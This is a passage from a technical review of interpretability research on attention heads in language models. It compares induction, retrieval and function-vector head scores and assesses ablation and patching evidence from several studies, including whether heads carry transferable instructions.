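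"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" proposes that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text. It measures in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 500th and the 50th token. In small models without MLP layers, removing induction heads eliminated almost all of the improvement in loss between those tokens. The paper reports no ablations on its largest models, where the evidence is mostly that induction heads and in-context learning appear at the same point in training. It acknowledges that some other change at that point could cause both.

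Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, scored heads on a different pattern. They hid a sentence, the "needle", in a long irrelevant text and asked a question that the model could answer only by repeating the sentence. A head gets a hit when the token it attends to most is in the needle and is also the token the model is generating. If $k$ is the set of needle tokens and $g_h$ the set of tokens on which head $h$ gets a hit, the retrieval score is

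$$S_{\text{ret}}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

A head with hits on nine of ten needle tokens scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues ran about 600 tests per model and called every head with an average score above 0.1 a retrieval head. Only 3 to 6% of heads met this threshold, and 45 to 73% never had a hit.

They then masked heads and tested the models on new needles. Masking the 50 highest-scoring heads brought every model's score below 50 out of 100, while masking random heads had a much smaller effect. This is good evidence for the top 50 as a group, but weaker evidence for a head that barely passes the threshold, because the retrieval score does not check whether the head's output helped produce the token. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that the retrieval score counts only literal copying, so it may also overlook heads that retrieve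 information for a paraphrase or for reasoning.

### Induction heads and function-vector heads

"In-context learning" also has a narrower meaning: learning a task from a few examples in the prompt, as in Nam and colleagues' antonym task. Induction heads are one candidate explanation for this ability. Another is function-vector heads, whose output represents the task itself. To find them, Yin and Steinhardt average a head's output over normal prompts for task $t$, giving $\bar h_t$. They then insert this average into a prompt $\tilde x$ with shuffled answers:

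$$S_{\text{FV}}(h) = f_y\big(\tilde x \mid h := \bar h_t\big) - f_y(\tilde x)$$

Here $f_y$ is the model's output for the right answer $y$. This is a denoising patch with an averaged output, so, unlike the induction score, it measures a causal effect.

Among 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, seven had no overlap between the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score. In the other five, the overlap was only 5 to 15%. But the scores were still related. In most models, the top function-vector heads were at about the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads ranked similarly high for function vectors.

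This correlation can mislead an ablation study even when the top 2% of heads by each score barely overlap. In a model with 1,024 heads, the top 2% is about 20 heads. Ablating the top 10% by induction score removes 102 heads, probably including many of the 20 strongest function-vector heads. A researcher who knows only the induction scores would attribute the damage to the loss of induction heads.

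Removing the heads with the highest induction scores lowered accuracy on example-based tasks more than removing random heads. Yin and Steinhardt then repeated the test but left the top 2% of function-vector heads in place. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads then lowered accuracy about as much as removing random ones. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still lowered accuracy far more than removing random heads. They used mean ablation and tested on tasks that were not used to compute the function-vector scores.

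The comparison favours function-vector heads in one respect, because they are selected by their causal effect on example-based tasks, while induction heads are selected by their attention to random tokens. It is therefore strong evidence that the induction pattern poorly predicts which heads these tasks need, but weaker evidence about what the important heads compute.

It also doesn't overturn the original ablations. On the loss-based measure, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap shrank in larger models. Much of the disagreement came from using one name for two abilities. Model size also matters, since the two kinds of head were about equally important to example-based tasks in the smallest model.

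A head's role can also change during training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many heads that became function-vector heads first had high induction scores, which later fell. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning induction helps the model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. Alternatively, these heads may do both jobs, with induction taking up a smaller share of their attention over time. Yin and Steinhardt consider this less likely because function-vector heads with low induction scores are important too.

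### Ranking, screening and removing heads

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, combines attention patterns with two other kinds of evidence. The first step ranks heads by how varied their output is. Xu collects a head's output at one token position over many prompts and computes the singular values $\sigma_i$ of the resulting matrix, which measure how much of the output lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The participation ratio is

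$$\mathrm{PR} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

$\mathrm{PR}$ is 1 if a head's output always lies along one direction and $n$ if it is spread evenly over $n$ directions. The method ranks heads by the sum of $\mathrm{PR}-1$ over training. Like FLAP's pruning score, this sum measures how much a head's output varies, not whether any answer depends on it.

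The second step checks every head for a pattern the task should require, such as attention to the previous token. Selectivity is the attention to the target position divided by a baseline for other positions. The paper's formula uses $1/(T-k)$ as the baseline, where $T$ is the number of tokens and $k$ the number of targets. With 256 tokens, selectivity could then be at most 255. The paper reports values in the tens of thousands, so the code presumably divides by the head's actual attention to other positions. Under either definition, a head at the induction threshold of 50 puts roughly 16 to 20% of its attention on the target.

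In the third step, Xu removes the selected heads together and compares the damage with that from removing random heads in the same layers. The next table shows accuracy in predicting repeated random tokens.

| Model | Heads removed | Intact | Selected heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 3 | 4.05% | 0.25% | 4.40% |
| OLMo-1B | 3 | 1.00% | 0.05% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 4 | 4.80% | 0.00% | 1.30% |

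Ablating the selected heads reduced accuracy more than ablating random heads in all three models, but the intact models were already very poor at the task. On 2,000 prompts, OLMo's correct answers fell from 20 to one. In OLMoE, ablating random heads also cut accuracy by almost three quarters.

Without the screen, the ranking includes false positives and misses induction heads. In a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters, removing the top six heads lowered accuracy from 16.1% to 0.85%, but three of them were previous-token heads. Removing any one of those three lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point, compared with 5 to 10 points for each induction head. Xu calls them false positives for induction. They may still be relevant to the task, because induction heads rely on information from previous-token heads, and removing previous-token heads as a group nearly eliminated induction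 in the three larger models. In Pythia-410M, the ranking's top 30 contained only three of the 11 heads that passed the induction screen. Removing all 11 reduced accuracy to zero.

Xu also trained one small model from six random seeds and found that the ranking picked different heads each time. In the model from one seed, removing the four selected heads lowered accuracy on a retrieval task from 53% to 27%. Removing instead four first-layer heads that the ranking had picked for a different seed lowered it to 25%. The ranking therefore probably missed relevant heads, although the published results don't include a control that removes random first-layer heads from that model.

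### Clusters of heads that are active together

Another way to find candidates is to look for heads whose attention tends to be concentrated when processing the same prompts. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) counts a head as "on" when its largest attention weight is above its own median. A statistical model called an Ising model estimates which pairs of heads tend to be on together after accounting for all the other heads, and a clustering algorithm uses these links to group the heads. Xu then zeroes a group and compares the damage with that from zeroing five random groups of the same size.

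In Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B, groups found on repeated tokens and on natural text all did more damage than the random groups. The result was different in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its MLP sub-networks for each token. On natural text, its clusters showed almost no agreement with known head types until Xu divided the texts into four sets by which sub-networks they activated. In one set, the agreement rose to 0.191. Ten random divisions of the same texts averaged 0.085 with a standard deviation of 0.035, so the agreement in that set was about three standard deviations above the random average.

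Yet removing a 22-head cluster from that set improved the model's predictions. Loss fell by 0.65 on the texts where Xu had found the cluster and by 1.25 on the others, compared with 0.08 and 0.20 for random heads. So a statistically real cluster doesn't necessarily help the model. Like the negative name movers, these heads still count as task-relevant. The model also predicted the other texts badly before the removal, which left plenty of room for improvement. Its loss of 7.65 on them corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 2,100 for the right token.

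The measures give different estimates of the damage. On the texts where Xu found the cluster, removing it lowered the correct token's logit by 1.52. Xu describes this as the wrong direction for a useful group, but by the paper's criteria a lower logit counts as damage. In Pythia-1B on natural text, removing a group lowered the logit by 3.00 while loss rose by only 0.05. Xu suggests that later layers compensate and recommends the logit as the main measure. A simpler explanation is that other tokens' logits fell too, since lowering all logits equally leaves the probabilities unchanged. Accuracy fell from 27.9% to 21.1%, so the group mattered, but the raw logit probably exaggerates how much.

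The z-scores are also unstable. Each z-score is the selected group's effect minus the average random effect, divided by the standard deviation of the random effects. The table compares two tests in OLMo-1B.

| Test | Rise in loss, selected heads | Random heads, mean | Random heads, standard deviation | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated tokens | 1.853 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 1.83 |
| Natural text | 1.435 | −0.121 | 0.043 | 36.4 |

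The first group raised the loss more, but its z-score is a twentieth of the second's. As Xu acknowledges, the second group's z-score of 36.4 largely reflects how similar the random effects happened to be. Five draws give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If random effects follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could easily be 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, which would put the second group's z-score between about 13 and 61. That group clearly stands out across the whole range, but the first group's z-score could be anywhere from 0.6 to 3.1.

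A single random draw can be even more misleading. In the three-step study, removing one random set from Pythia-1B raised accuracy on repeated tokens from 4% to 36%. Xu tried eight more random sets, which gave accuracies from 0.65% to 28%, with an average of 8%, and could not explain the large increase.

### Sharp patterns without function

Xu also tested heads at earlier stages of training, labelling them by their roles in the finished models. At step 512, the heads that would become previous-token heads in Pythia-1B already had a sharp attention pattern (selectivity of 74) and varied output (participation ratio of 32), but removing them lowered the loss and left accuracy unchanged. Xu doesn't explain this result. The heads that would later use their output may not have formed yet, since Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appear around step 1,000.

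The opposite happened in OLMo-1B at step 1,000. Heads that would later attend mainly to the first token had a selectivity of only 0.6, yet removing them lowered accuracy by 6.1 standard deviations more than removing random heads. Xu concludes that the heads' function came before their attention pattern. The ablation shows that the heads were already important, but not that they already did the same job as at the end of training. They may have had a different role earlier, like the induction heads that became function-vector heads.

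### How the choice of score changes the heads

Small choices in how an attention score is measured can change most of the heads it selects. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* examined scores that rank heads by their attention to a relevant part of an image. It used every combination of two question types, three sets of token positions from which to measure attention, and two image collections, which gave 12 lists of 100 heads for Qwen3-VL-8B.

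Two lists from different halves of the same data shared 96 to 99 heads, so sampling error was small. The median overlap was 84 heads when the image collection changed, 55 when the question type changed, and 49 when the positions changed. The lists depended heavily on how the score defined attention to the image.

The study then tested the lists in two ways. It blocked the heads' attention to the image and measured how much less probable the right answer became, and it forced the heads to attend to a chosen part of the image to see whether that steered the answer. For lists scored by attention from the words of a question such as "Find the truck", blocking the heads lowered the probability of the right answer by about 0.12 more than it did on an unrelated image. That was 17 to 19 standard deviations above the average of 250 random sets. Blocking had almost no effect for lists based on attention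 from the last token of the prompt, or for the 100 heads with the most attention to images overall (−0.002), so a head can attend heavily to an image without being necessary for answering questions about it.

Steering gave no such separation, and none of the 12 lists reliably beat its random controls. The most necessary list scored 0.148, while its controls averaged 0.147. Individual random sets from the same layers as the selected heads scored between −0.34 and 0.84. With a spread this wide, a single random set can make almost any list look effective or useless, and two earlier studies of visual heads each used only one. However, the steering was extremely strong, and a pilot suggested that several lists do differ from random heads at a weaker setting.

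### Readable information and dormant routes

Researchers also infer a head's role from what a simple classifier can read in its output, such as which operation the prompt requires, but later layers may not use that information. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, cites this problem and a related one that Makelov, Lange and Nanda described in 2023. They showed that patching only a chosen direction or subspace of an activation can change the answer through a dormant route that the model does not normally use for the task.

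Suppose, for example, that the input $x$ is 1 or −1. Head A writes the number $a = x$, and head B writes two numbers, $b_1 = x$ and $b_2 = 0$. The model's output is $y = a + 2b_2$. The output doesn't depend on $b_1$, and although $b_2$ could affect it, $b_2$ never varies.

| Run | $a$ | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | Output $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x = 1$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $x = -1$ | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| $x = 1$, all of B's output from $x = -1$ | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
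| $x = 1$, only the direction $(1, 1)$ of B's output from $x = -1$ | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

In the last row, the patch shifts B's output along the direction $(1,1)$ by the amount B's two outputs differ in that direction, which adds −1 to both numbers. The two outputs differ only in $b_1$, but the patch also writes half of that difference to $b_2$, which reverses the answer. A classifier can therefore read $x$ perfectly from head B, and a subspace patch can switch the output, even though the model never uses B for this task. Patching B's whole output reveals that the subspace result is misleading.

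In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues argued that Makelov's definition of an illusion also covers explanations that most people would accept as correct. They attributed the cases found in real models to how Makelov's team trained and evaluated the subspaces. The example above shows that such an error is possible but does not establish how common it is. Whole-head patching avoids this version of the error because it never creates a mixed output that the head did not produce.

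### Moving a computation to another prompt

Quirke asked whether heads that pass the usual tests carry an instruction that works elsewhere. The study used versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral with 7 to 8 billion parameters and five types of problem: arithmetic, comparisons, properties of numbers, dates and clock times. It applied four tests:

1. **Necessity.** Zeroing the head harms the target problems more than the others.
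2. **Readability.** A simple classifier can predict the type of problem or operation from the head's output.
3. **Same-prompt repair.** Restoring the head's original output, at the prompt's tokens or at the answer's, undoes the damage from zeroing it.
4. **Cross-prompt transfer.** Moving the head's output to a prompt that asks for a different operation makes the model perform the original one.

Clock-time problems in Qwen looked like a good candidate for transfer between prompts. Zeroing five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on any other type of problem. Classifiers could read task information from the selected heads. Restoring the output of the leading head, 0.0, at the prompt's tokens repaired 0.82 of the damage, while restoring it at the answer's tokens repaired only 0.06, so most of the head's effect comes before the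 model starts to answer.

Suppose one prompt asks for the time three hours after 2:00 and another asks for the time three hours before 2:00. If head 0.0 carries the instruction to add, patching its output from the first prompt into the second should make 5:00 more probable. Quirke found that such patches raised the log-probability of the source prompt's answer by 1.209, making that answer 3.4 times as probable. Without a control, this increase would look like a successful transfer.

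The control moved the head's output between prompts that asked for the same operation in different surface forms. This raised the corresponding log-probability by 1.338, making the probability about 3.8 times as high, although there was no new operation to transfer. Implausible answers in the right format also became more probable. The patch evidently carried broader information about the source prompt. The study gives no confidence intervals for the two effects, so the figures don't establish that the control effect is larger, but they provide no evidence that the head transfers addition.

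Other heads also repaired their own prompt without transferring an operation:

| Model and problem type | Head | Damage repaired at prompt tokens | Change in log-probability of the source answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | 0.0 | 0.82 | 1.209 (control 1.338) |
| Llama, properties of numbers | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.001 |
| Llama, comparisons | 8.11 | 0.95 | −0.21 |
| Llama, comparisons | 6.4 | 1.04 | −0.02 |
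| Mistral, dates | 25.12 | 1.02 | 0.001 |

One reason may be that the target prompt still contains its own instruction. If several heads carry "subtract", replacing the output of one leaves the others in place, just as denoising a single component has little effect when it works only in combination with others. Moving five date heads together in Mistral changed the log-probability by only −0.006, but heads outside those five, or MLP layers, could also be involved in the instruction.

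Quirke ran the full transfer test on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and problem type, with 25 problems per type. Two further experiments checked whether the method could detect a transferable instruction. In one, adding a function vector to Qwen raised the success rate from 0.267 to 0.800 on prompts that didn't specify the task. The same vector had no effect on prompts with an explicit opposite instruction, the harder condition under which the heads were tested.

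The second experiment used a small transformer trained to add and subtract. In one of three training runs, the model developed a compact signal for the operation, and changing that signal overrode the instruction in 94% of cases, compared with 33% for the strongest random change. The other two runs developed no strong signal to test. This shows that an override is possible in principle, but the signal was in the residual stream of a toy model, not in the output of a head in a large one. The tests therefore have not shown that the heads contain a portable instruction, though the failed transfers don't rule it out.
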